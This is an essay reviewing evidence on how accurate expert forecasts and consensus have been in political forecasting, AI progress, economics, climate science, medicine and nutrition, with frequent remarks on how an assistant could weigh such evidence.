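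Tetlock found large differences in accuracy between two kinds of expert. *Hedgehogs* explain most events with one big idea, while *foxes* draw on many ideas and are more willing to change their minds. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with less than 7% for the worst hedgehogs. Foxes did better in their own fields than outsiders did, but hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than in others, perhaps because specialist knowledge gave them more ways to defend their big idea.

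Tetlock's experts also had no rewards for accuracy, no training in using probabilities and no prompt feedback, according to *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017). Tetlock and his colleagues tried to fix this in the Good Judgment Project, their entry in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. The same paper reports that the project showed its volunteer forecasters their scores, ranked them on leaderboards, and gave some of them an hour of training.

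Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a given date. On average they were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time. Training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people who worked alone. The gap was 0.7 points among trained people who worked in teams. Forecasters weren't well calibrated at the extremes, though. Forecasts they called certain came true 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time.

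Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not much more accurate or better calibrated. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said the Good Judgment Project suggested that people could identify and develop forecasting talent in ways his earlier work had missed. The project's most accurate forecasters became known as *superforecasters*.

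These results apply mainly to short-range questions. The average question stayed open for 114 days. People could update their forecasts as often as they liked, and both their confidence and their accuracy rose as the closing date approached. Good calibration over a few months, with regular feedback, doesn't show that anyone can be well calibrated about the next 30 years.

### Social scientists and forecasters of AI

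Researchers who study a trend may not be able to predict it. For *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues asked teams of scientists to forecast American life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and other social measures. In the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and made forecasts for each of the next 12 months, starting in May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams entered a second tournament with newer data.

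Grossmann and colleagues compared the scientists' forecasts with three simple rules. One predicted the average of past values, another assumed a random walk (in which the best guess for next month is this month's value), and the third extended a straight-line trend. The researchers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public. On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the simple rules or the public's combined forecast.

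The pandemic made the year unusual to predict, both for the scientists and for the simple rules. Expertise helped somewhat, since scientists who had studied the subject were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. An assistant asked whether Americans will be happier next year could reasonably start from the recent average and then see whether specialists have a good reason to expect a change.

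Forecasts of AI progress show that a good record on one subject may not carry over to another. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had the best record on geopolitical events, but they and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

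Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like this by December 2027.

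An assistant that chose its experts by their record in forecasting geopolitics would have trusted the superforecasters over the AI researchers and been less accurate. Dismissing company leaders because they profit from optimism would have meant ignoring some of the better forecasts. Todd says that it would have been sensible to assume that whatever the leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months.

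Many of these misses, like the missed recessions of 2009, probably share a cause. Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow down would have guessed too low on mathematics, coding and revenue all at once. Todd says his own early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it.

Some forecasts predicted faster AI progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario, which had predicted extremely rapid progress. They found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this figure to about 75%. According to Todd, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

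### Economists

An and colleagues found that economic forecasters miss nearly every recession a year or more ahead. But they used average growth forecasts, which give little information about how sure the forecasters were. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly panel, forecasters assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes, such as growth between 1% and 2% or between 2% and 3%, which makes it possible to check their confidence.

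*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* covers 16,559 forecasts made in the survey since 1968. The Irish Times (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident on average but correct only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right two-thirds of the time. An assistant that repeated a typical forecaster's confidence in a range would therefore overstate the chance of being right by a factor of more than two.

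People other than economists are overconfident too. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the true value, as few as half of those ranges may contain it.

The size of the problem also depends on how far ahead economists are looking. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, covers forecasts from 1982 to 2022. It compares each squared forecast error with the variance that the forecaster's own probabilities implied:

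average of (forecast error)² / (stated variance)

A ratio of 1 means that forecasters were as uncertain as they should have been. The ratio was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, so forecasters were overconfident. It was below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, so they were slightly more accurate than they thought.

Suppose an economist expects growth of 2% next year, with about a two-thirds chance that it will be between 1% and 3%. If the ratio is 4, the typical error is twice as large as the economist thinks, and the chance of growth in that range is about 38% (assuming errors follow a bell curve). If the ratio is 2, the chance is about 52%.

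These estimates are rough. For output growth, the evidence of overconfidence is statistically clear only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the data are consistent with no overconfidence at any horizon.

The two sets of results seem to conflict, since one shows severe overconfidence overall and the other shows none at short range. They may differ partly because they measure error differently. If an economist is sure that growth will be between 2% and 3% and it turns out to be 3.1%, the forecast is a complete miss on a test based on ranges but a small error on one based on squared errors. The second test is more relevant to a user who wants to know roughly how the economy will do.

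Several researchers think forecasters rely too much on their own judgement. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma (*Belief Distortions and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, 2022) used machine learning to work out what forecasters could have learned from public information, and found that forecasters gave too much weight to their own judgement instead. Broer and Kohlhas (*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*) found that professionals revise their forecasts too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie (*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, 2025) attribute biases in professional forecasts to too much faith in information that other people don't have.

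If they are right, an assistant could correct part of the error without being a better economist. For example, when an individual forecaster cuts a growth forecast from 2% to 1%, the assistant could move its own estimate to 1.3%. It would need data on past revisions to know how far to move, and a correction that suits one forecaster may not suit the panel's average.

Economists have missed recessions and have also predicted ones that didn't happen. According to the economist Dean Baker, none of the 50 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey in autumn 2000 predicted a recession in 2001, but one began that year. The Philadelphia Fed's panel expected average growth of 3.3%, and the economy grew by 0.8%. In late 2022, many economists expected a US recession in 2023, but the economy kept growing.

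The 2023 episode is weaker evidence against economists than it may seem. We can infer little from one miss by a forecaster who gave a recession a 60% chance, though it would count more against one who had said 95%. An and colleagues also might not have counted it as a false alarm, since a forecaster can think a short recession is likely and still expect slight growth over the whole year.

### Climate scientists

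Climate projections take longer to check. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed. They left a 2007 projection out of the main analysis because ten years of data were not enough to judge it. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

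By this test, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming. Four predicted too much warming and three too little.

A projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because people emit more or less than the modellers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by using *forcing*, which is the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Greenhouse gases increase forcing, and researchers measure it in watts per square metre. For each projection and for the observations, they calculated how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause:

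implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicted 0.9°C of warming from a forcing increase of 1.5, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The model predicted 50% more warming than occurred. But multiplying warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives about 2.2°C per doubling for both the prediction and the outcome, so the error came from the model's emissions assumptions rather than its physics.

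With this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. The best-known example is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Its middle scenario, which they considered the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, so its warming per unit of forcing was about 21% too high (1.54 / 1.27), which is within the uncertainty.

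Adjusting for forcing doesn't always make a projection look more accurate. A 1970 projection by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell matched the observed temperatures but failed once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for forcing. Like several others from the 1970s, it ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made the model too sensitive, and left out gases other than carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. These errors partly cancelled, so comparing temperatures alone would have overstated the model's accuracy.

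The result of 14 out of 17 would be stronger evidence if the projections were independent, but three of them are scenarios from Hansen's 1988 paper. A poor projection can also pass if the period is short or noisy, because that makes the confidence interval wide.

Hausfather and colleagues also calculated each projection's skill compared with a forecast of no change. Skill averaged 0.69 both with and without the adjustment. But a forecast of no change is easy to beat in a warming world, whereas Tetlock compared his experts with rules that extended recent trends. For climate projections from the 1990s, extending the trend would have been much harder to beat than assuming no warming. This objection is weaker for projections from the 1970s, when people thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have been less accurate than predicting no change, and most of the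 modellers correctly predicted substantial warming.

Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a second test, from 2025, in which Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared projected sea-level rise with the actual rise. In 1996, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected that the seas would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and they rose by 9. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 centimetre.

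The 1996 projection of total sea-level rise was nearly right partly because its errors cancelled, and they may not keep cancelling. Researchers now think there is a small chance that ice sheets could collapse catastrophically before 2100. An assistant asked about a house by the sea in 2100 can cite the projection as evidence that scientists understood the overall rise, but it would be a poor basis for confidence about Antarctic ice.

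Climate models are also less reliable for particular regions than for the whole world. In *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*, Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well models reproduce 27 features of the changing climate. They rated ten as successes, including global temperature, Arctic warming and the total amount of water vapour in the air. For seven more, the models got the direction of change right but not its size, or may have matched observations for the wrong reasons. Six were clear failures, and four were too uncertain to judge.

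Climate models' most prominent failure is in the tropical Pacific. In most models, the eastern side warms more than the western side over recent decades, but in reality the difference between the warm west and the cooler east grew. Of 495 simulations covering 1979 to 2023, only one had a trend in this difference as large as the best estimate of the observed trend, and only 20 had one as large as the low end of the estimates.

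The Southern Ocean has also differed from model simulations. Its surface cooled slightly instead of warming, and Antarctic sea ice grew for decades instead of shrinking, before contracting suddenly in recent years. Simpson and colleagues think this mismatch may be connected to the one in the Pacific, and that the Pacific one probably affects global temperature as well.

Regional climate projections sometimes understate the danger. Summers in western and central Europe have warmed faster than the models indicated, and heat extremes have increased more. If a farmer there asked about summers in 2050, an assistant should be confident that they will be hotter but much less confident about how much hotter, and it shouldn't assume that the models are too alarming.

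The list of failures may be misleading. Simpson and colleagues point out that researchers probably find it easier to publish a mismatch than a success, and that checking enough regions and periods will turn up some mismatches by chance. Some mismatches came from errors in the observations. Researchers thought cold extremes in the northern winter were increasing, contrary to the models, until others corrected for changes in where the measurements came from.

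But some of the successes aren't forecasts either. The simulations cover past decades, and modellers ran them with estimates of the actual emissions and other forcings. Modellers may also have adjusted some models to fit the historical record. Reproducing a trend after it has happened is easier than predicting it, as the 1970s projections did.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Hausfather and colleagues judged climate scientists on conditional forecasts and did not penalize them for getting emissions wrong. An and colleagues judged economists on unconditional forecasts, so an economist who failed to predict a recession that followed an oil shock got no credit for knowing how oil shocks affect the economy.

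In principle, researchers could rerun economic models with the actual oil prices and interest rates, but it is hard to decide which conditions to supply. Over a few decades, emissions depend mostly on population, technology and policy, so supplying them to a climate model doesn't reveal how the climate responds. Interest rates and consumer spending, however, respond to the economy. If researchers supplied the fact that consumers had stopped spending, they would be supplying much of the result the model is meant to predict. Economists might still do better on such a test, but their record so far doesn't show whether they would.

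The Good Judgment Project asked 72 conditional questions, such as how likely a North Korean nuclear test would be if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and how likely if it didn't. Once the researchers knew which condition had come true, they scored only the forecast for that condition. This method needs no adjustment, but it wouldn't work for climate projections, because real emissions never follow a scenario exactly.

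The other big difference is that people usually judge climate scientists on long-run averages and economists on turning points. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C a decade, while individual years typically land 0.1°C above or below the trend. Over 30 years the trend adds 0.6°C, much more than the yearly variation. From one year to the next it adds only 0.02°C, so a bet that next year will be warmer than this one would win only about 56% of the time. Climate scientists would look far worse if judged on that bet, and economists would look better if judged on whether a country will be richer in 30 years.

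Given these records, an assistant can rely more on a projection of global warming for a given level of emissions than on a forecast made this spring about a recession next year. The comparison is unfair, and it doesn't show that climate scientists are better forecasters than economists. But a user deciding whether to change jobs still needs to know whether a recession is likely.

How much the fields differ overall is harder to say, because accuracy varies so much within each of them.

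| Forecasts and measure | Weaker result | Stronger result |
|---|---|---|
| Political experts: variation in outcomes explained | under 7% (worst hedgehogs) | 20% (best foxes) |
| Recession calls: skill compared with always saying "no recession" | −0.02 (April of the year before) | 0.56 (October of the year itself) |
| Global temperature: skill compared with predicting no change | 0.19 (a 1971 projection) | 0.93 (a 1981 projection) |

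Within each row, the numbers vary with the forecaster in politics, the time of year in economics, and the models and their assumptions in climate science. Numbers in different rows aren't comparable, even where both are skill scores, because the simple rules the forecasts are scored against aren't equally good.

To compare the fields properly, researchers would need to collect new forecasts. Each field would have to give probabilities for many quantities, over the same periods ahead, including both averages and turning points. Forecasters would state their conditions in advance, and researchers would score everyone against the same kind of rule, such as extending the recent trend. They could then split the variation in skill into two parts:

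total variance = variance between the fields' averages + average variance within fields

Suppose three fields had average skills of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each field. The variance would be about 0.027 between fields and 0.09 within them, so differences between fields would account for only about 23% of the total variance. An assistant that knew the field but not the kind of question would lack most of the information it needed. If the standard deviation within fields were 0.1 instead, differences between fields would account for about 73%, and a simple ranking of fields would be a good guide.

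Short-range forecasts could start to supply this data within a year or two. Forecasts for 2050 couldn't supply it until 2050, when experts will probably be using different models.

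## How often medical and nutritional consensus has been overturned

For most medical advice, a single patient's outcome can't show whether the advice was right. A doctor who recommends elastic stockings after a stroke is claiming that they make a blood clot less likely, but no one can observe the same patient both with and without them. Researchers have to compare groups of patients. If they decide at random who wears stockings, the groups should be alike in other ways, so a large difference in clots probably comes from the stockings.

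National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots until a 2009 trial tested them in 2,527 patients. Clots formed in 10% of the patients who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, while adverse events occurred in 5% of wearers and 1% of the others. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) list this as a reversal in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They define a reversal as an established practice that a randomised trial finds to be no better than an older or lesser one, whether or not it harms patients.

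### Three counts of reversals

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed ten years of original articles in the New England Journal of Medicine. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 981 examined something new and 363 tested something doctors already did. Of those 363, 146 reversed the practice (40%), 138 upheld it (38%) and 79 were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues later searched three journals and found 396 reversals among 3,017 randomised trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, 24% were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals and reports a lower rate.

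| Journals and years | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| JAMA and the Lancet, 2003–2017; New England Journal of Medicine, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Medicine as a whole can have only one reversal rate, so at least some of the variation among these three comes from which trials the journals published and how the reviewers classified them.

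### Why a reversal rate isn't the chance that a guideline is wrong

Trials are expensive, and people are more likely to fund one if they already doubt the practice, so the practices that get tested are not a random sample. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 common practices are useless. If researchers test half of the useless ones and 8% of the others, they will run 122 trials and reverse 50 practices. The reversal rate among tested practices is 41%, although only 10% of all the practices are useless.

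The bias could also run the other way. Doctors may be so sure a useless practice works that nobody thinks a trial is worth running, or that withholding the treatment from half the patients would be ethical. Companies have little reason to test an old drug that anyone can now manufacture. Journal editors also select among trials, since one that overturns a common medical practice is more interesting than one that confirms it.

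Many of the reversed practices never had a consensus behind them. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline included it or if they could show that people used it outside trials. Their examples include wearable fitness trackers for weight loss and vitamin A for newborns in Africa, even though the World Health Organization had said there was too little evidence to make a recommendation on vitamin A. They also counted trials rather than separate practices, so heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine appears twice among the 20 examples they describe in detail.

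Some reversals may themselves be mistaken. One of the 20 examples is a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the result was consistent with both a useful benefit and no benefit. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening, recommended mammograms every two years from age 40.

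Herrera-Perez and colleagues checked each reversal against systematic reviews, which combine all the studies on a question. They removed 19 that the reviews contradicted. Of the 396 that remained, reviews confirmed 209 and were inconclusive on 109, and no review covered the other 78. Counting only the confirmed ones would lower the rate from 24% to about 13%.

These studies show that long use is weak evidence that a treatment works, since hundreds of treatments were in use before a trial found no benefit. An assistant shouldn't use the studies to tell a patient that their doctor's guideline has a 40% or 13% chance of being wrong. It would be more useful to know whether anyone has tested the particular treatment, and how well.

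### How GRADE rates evidence

Many guideline committees use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome separately, so the evidence about a stent could have one rating for survival and another for chest pain.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists five reasons for lowering the rating:

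- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- imprecision, usually because there were too few patients or events
- inconsistency between the studies' results
- indirectness, when the studies tested different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
- publication bias, when unfavourable results never appeared in print

Observational evidence can get a higher rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it. Nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke for 40 years, but the link between smoking and lung cancer is so strong, and the risk rises so steadily with the number of cigarettes, that it would be absurd to leave the evidence at its starting rating of "low".

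*Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline for the Assessment and Management of Low Back Pain* gives the usual definitions of the certainty levels. High certainty means strong confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means that the true effect probably differs substantially from it. *GRADE certainty ratings*, by Murad, Mayer and colleagues, discusses a more exact definition from 2017, in which certainty is about whether the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. The choice of threshold can change the rating. If trials suggest that a drug prevents between 1 and 30 deaths per 1,000 patients, a committee could be highly certain that it prevents some deaths but not that it prevents at least ten.

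GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, and committees often make recommendations on weak evidence because doctors have to act. Of 128 recommendations on treating infection in sepsis, 60% rested on very low certainty evidence and none on high certainty evidence, according to *Quality of guidelines for infection management in sepsis*. Only an eighth of them were strong.

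Cardiologists, who use their own grading scheme, are more willing to make strong recommendations without the best evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 10,923 recommendations from 2013 to 2024. About half (5,338) were in the strongest class, which tells doctors they should do something. Only 1,535 recommendations of any class rested on the best grade of evidence, so at least 71% of the strongest recommendations rested on something weaker. An assistant that takes "is recommended" in a cardiology guideline to mean the best grade of evidence will usually be wrong.

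### Whether better grades last longer

The most direct test is to compare recommendations before and after committees update their guidelines. This is tedious, since only 12% of the updated guidelines studied by Ghazal, Khabsa and colleagues (2026) specified a way of highlighting what had changed. Unmarked changes presumably also make it easier for language models to repeat advice that experts have dropped.

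Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) compared successive versions of 11 American cardiology guidelines. The older versions contained 619 recommendations in the strongest class. The newer versions kept 80% of these, weakened or reversed 9%, and left out the other 11%. Among recommendations whose level of evidence was given in the older versions, the newer versions kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81.0% of those based on one trial or on observational data, and 73.7% of those based on opinion.

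This apparently steady trend mostly disappears after adjusting for differences between guidelines. Compared with recommendations based on several trials, those based on opinion then had about 3.1 times the odds of being weakened, reversed or left out, and those based on one trial or observational data had about 3.5 times the odds. The latter therefore held up no better than recommendations based on opinion.

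Keeping a recommendation also doesn't show that it was right. A committee can keep repeating bad advice if nobody tests it, and nobody may ever test advice that rests on opinion. The real difference in reliability could therefore be larger than the gap between 90.5% and 73.7%.

In *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues examined 150 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in them. They checked whether each result kept its direction and statistical significance when reviewers added new data.

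| Certainty of the original evidence | Reviews | Result unchanged after update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

Again the best grade stands out and the others are hard to tell apart. There were only 29 high-certainty reviews, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. Some of the stability also comes from updated reviews still including the old trials. If a review pooled 20,000 patients and the update adds 2,000, the result will barely change, even if all the old trials share a flaw.

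The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. In *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects*, a conference abstract on the same number of Cochrane reviews, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues found that 53% of high-certainty estimates stayed within 5% of their old value, compared with 25% of the rest. An assistant that quotes a high-certainty estimate can be confident that the treatment helps, but should still round the size of the benefit.

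Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, found no systematic difference in effect size between low- and high-quality evidence. A low grade is therefore a reason to widen the range around an estimate in both directions, rather than to assume that the true effect is smaller.

Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues reported less favourable results in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015), which tested a US government agency's version of GRADE on 160 bodies of evidence. They used the C-index, which is the chance that a result that stayed stable had a better grade than one that changed, with ties counting as half. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They concluded that many of the low grades were too strict.

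This conflicts less with the Cochrane results than it seems to. The counts behind the table above give a C-index of about 0.60, which is hardly better. High-certainty results are very stable, but they make up only 19% of the reviews, and the other three grades do little to predict which results will last. An assistant can therefore learn a lot from a "high" rating but should give little weight to the difference between "moderate" and "low".

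### Diet studies and trials

Most of the evidence on diet and disease, including processed meat, comes from cohort studies, which record what people eat and follow them for years. One way to assess the field is therefore to look at questions studied in both cohorts and trials.

In 2011 the statisticians Stanley Young and Alan Karr published a comparison of claims from observational studies with the results of randomised trials. According to NISS, the American statistics institute where they worked, they found 12 articles in prominent journals that reported randomised tests of 52 such claims, many of them about vitamins. The trials confirmed none of the claims and found a significant effect in the opposite direction for five.

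Stanford researcher John Ioannidis had found a similar pattern in highly cited medical research. According to slides from NISS, later studies contradicted or weakened five of six findings from non-randomised studies, compared with nine of 39 from randomised ones. In 2018 he pointed out that if published estimates in nutrition described cause and effect, eating 12 hazelnuts a day would add about 12 years to a person's life. That effect is implausible. As in the earlier example of red meat, people who eat nuts probably differ from other people in ways the studies didn't fully measure.

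The most systematic reply comes from Lukas Schwingshackl's group at the University of Freiburg. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, object that both critics and defenders of the field had relied on selected examples. The group instead searched for systematic reviews and matched trials with cohort studies on the same question. For each pair they calculated:

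ratio of risk ratios = risk ratio in the trial / risk ratio in the cohort study

A risk ratio of 0.80 means that people who ate the food, followed the diet or took the supplement had a 20% lower risk of disease than people who didn't. If a cohort study finds a risk ratio of 0.80 and a trial finds 0.90, dividing the trial's result by the cohort study's gives about 1.13. A result of 1 would mean that the two studies agree.

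On average, randomised trials and cohort studies agree very well. The group's first comparison gave an average ratio of 1.09. *Evaluating agreement between evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* (Stadelmaier, Beyerbach and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with new pairs and found a ratio of 1.04. The 2025 study, which matched individual trials and cohorts more closely, found 1.00.

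An average of 1 can hide large errors, though, if cohort studies overstate the benefits of some foods and understate the benefits of others. In the 2025 study, the 95% prediction interval, the range where the ratio for a new pair should fall, ran from 0.64 to 1.56. So if a cohort study finds that a diet cuts risk by 20%, a matching trial might find anything from a 49% cut to a 25% increase.

The direction of the effect is not much more dependable. In 32 of the 54 pairs with a yes-or-no outcome, such as getting cancer, the trial and the cohort study found effects in the same direction. But about 70% of the trials and 74% of the cohort studies found a benefit, and two unrelated sets of studies with those proportions would also be expected to match about 32 times. This undercuts the conclusion of Stadelmaier and colleagues that cohort studies confirmed most of the trials' findings. It doesn't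 show that cohort studies are uninformative, because many of the true effects are probably close to zero, where the direction a study finds is mostly luck.

How often the studies agree also depends on what counts as agreement. In 2025, 53 of 64 pairs counted as agreeing because the difference between their results wasn't statistically significant, a standard that is easy to meet when the trial is small. In 2024, the group counted a pair as agreeing only if both results were significant in the same direction or both were clearly close to no effect, and 15 of 79 pairs qualified.

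The most useful number for an assistant may be 1.10, the average ratio in the 2024 sensitivity analyses among pairs in which the cohort studies pointed to a benefit. Where they pointed to no effect or harm, the average was 0.88. Cohort studies thus tended to exaggerate by about a tenth in either direction, and the two errors partly cancelled in the overall average. Part of this exaggeration is chance, because striking results are more likely to have been inflated by random error. But a user who has read that a diet cuts risk by 20% should expect a trial to find a reduction closer to 12%.

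### Why the two scores differ so much

Young and Karr counted claims that a food or vitamin had an effect. The Freiburg group also included questions on which cohort studies had found no effect. For example, cohort studies and trials agree that vitamin C has no effect on prostate cancer, and the group counted this as a success in its 2025 study. Young and Karr's method would have excluded this case because there was no claimed effect to test.

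Supplements explain some of the remaining difference between trials and cohort studies. A trial might give people 2,000 units of vitamin D a day, while the matching cohort studies compare people with high and low vitamin D in their blood. People with low levels may be ill or rarely go outdoors, and people in the trial may already have had plenty. In the 2024 study, the average ratio was 1.20 for mismatched pairs like this, 1.07 when both sides studied supplements, and 0.93 when both studied what people ate. The 2025 study left out the mismatched pairs, which may partly explain why its average was closer to 1.

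Confounding is another problem, as Ioannidis's hazelnut example illustrates. Reviewers rated more than half of the cohort studies in the 2025 sample at high or very high risk of bias, mostly because the researchers hadn't adequately adjusted for factors such as alcohol and physical activity. Oddly, the best trials agreed exactly, on average, with the high-risk cohort studies, while the six pairs that matched the best trials with somewhat better cohort studies had a ratio of 1.27. Stadelmaier and colleagues suggest that different biases may have offset each other, but with so few pairs, the result could also be due to chance.

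Trials can provide weaker evidence than the cohort studies they are compared with. The 2024 study's largest disagreement in one direction was over the Mediterranean diet and breast cancer. The trial evidence showed a much bigger benefit than the cohort studies did, but it was based on only 35 cases of cancer, compared with 35,338 in the cohort studies.

None of this helps much with a question like whether processed meat causes bowel cancer. Of the 64 pairs in the 2025 study, 40 were about vitamins and other micronutrients, 18 about whole diets and only six about particular foods. Half of the trials lasted about four years or less. The Freiburg results are a good reason not to dismiss cohort studies, but they can't show whether claims tested only in cohort studies are correct.

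### Peanuts in infancy

In 1998 the British government advised parents with a family history of allergies to keep peanuts away from their children until age three. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice for high-risk children in 2000. The idea was plausible, since a child can't react to a food they never eat, but no large trial had tested it.

In 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew its advice to delay introducing peanuts, having concluded that there was too little evidence for it. In the same year, researchers reported that peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain (1.85%) as among Jewish children in Israel (0.17%), where babies often eat peanut snacks. This suggested that eating peanuts early might prevent the allergy, but the two groups could have differed in other ways.

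The LEAP trial, published in 2015, showed that feeding peanut to high-risk infants reduces their chance of developing a peanut allergy. Researchers randomly assigned 640 babies aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or avoid it. At age five, 17.2% of the avoiders were allergic to peanuts, compared with 3.2% of the eaters. In 2017, US guidelines recommended giving peanut to such infants from as early as four to six months, after an allergy test.

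So the experts' advice had probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent. An assistant that followed it in 2003 would have done harm. By checking the grade of evidence, an assistant could have learned that the advice rested largely on opinion, but not that the opposite advice was right. The best answer it could have given was that doctors recommended waiting but didn't have good evidence for it, which would at least have warned parents that the advice might change.

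The trial excluded babies who already had a strong reaction to peanut on a skin test, so an assistant shouldn't tell the parents of a baby with severe eczema to start peanut butter at home without first asking a doctor about testing.

### Hormone therapy after menopause

By the 1990s hormone therapy was among the most commonly prescribed treatments in the United States. Many women took it for hot flushes, but doctors also recommended it to prevent heart disease, because observational studies had found that the disease was around a third to a half less common in women on hormones. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised women to consider hormones for prevention.

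The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the study in July 2002, after about five years. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were:

- 7 more heart attacks and other coronary events
- 8 more strokes
- 8 more blood clots in the lungs
- 8 more invasive breast cancers
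- 6 fewer bowel cancers
- 5 fewer hip fractures

Women who had chosen to take hormones were healthier and wealthier than those who hadn't, and earlier researchers had credited the hormones with much of the difference in health. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration put its most prominent warning on these drugs, and prescriptions fell sharply.

Doctors then made a different mistake by applying the trial's results to younger women. The women in the trial were 63 on average, whereas most women who want treatment for hot flushes are around 50 and have much lower risks of heart disease and stroke. In GRADE's terms, the evidence was indirect for them. Later analyses by age were more reassuring about women in their fifties, especially those taking oestrogen alone, although splitting a trial into subgroups makes chance findings more likely.

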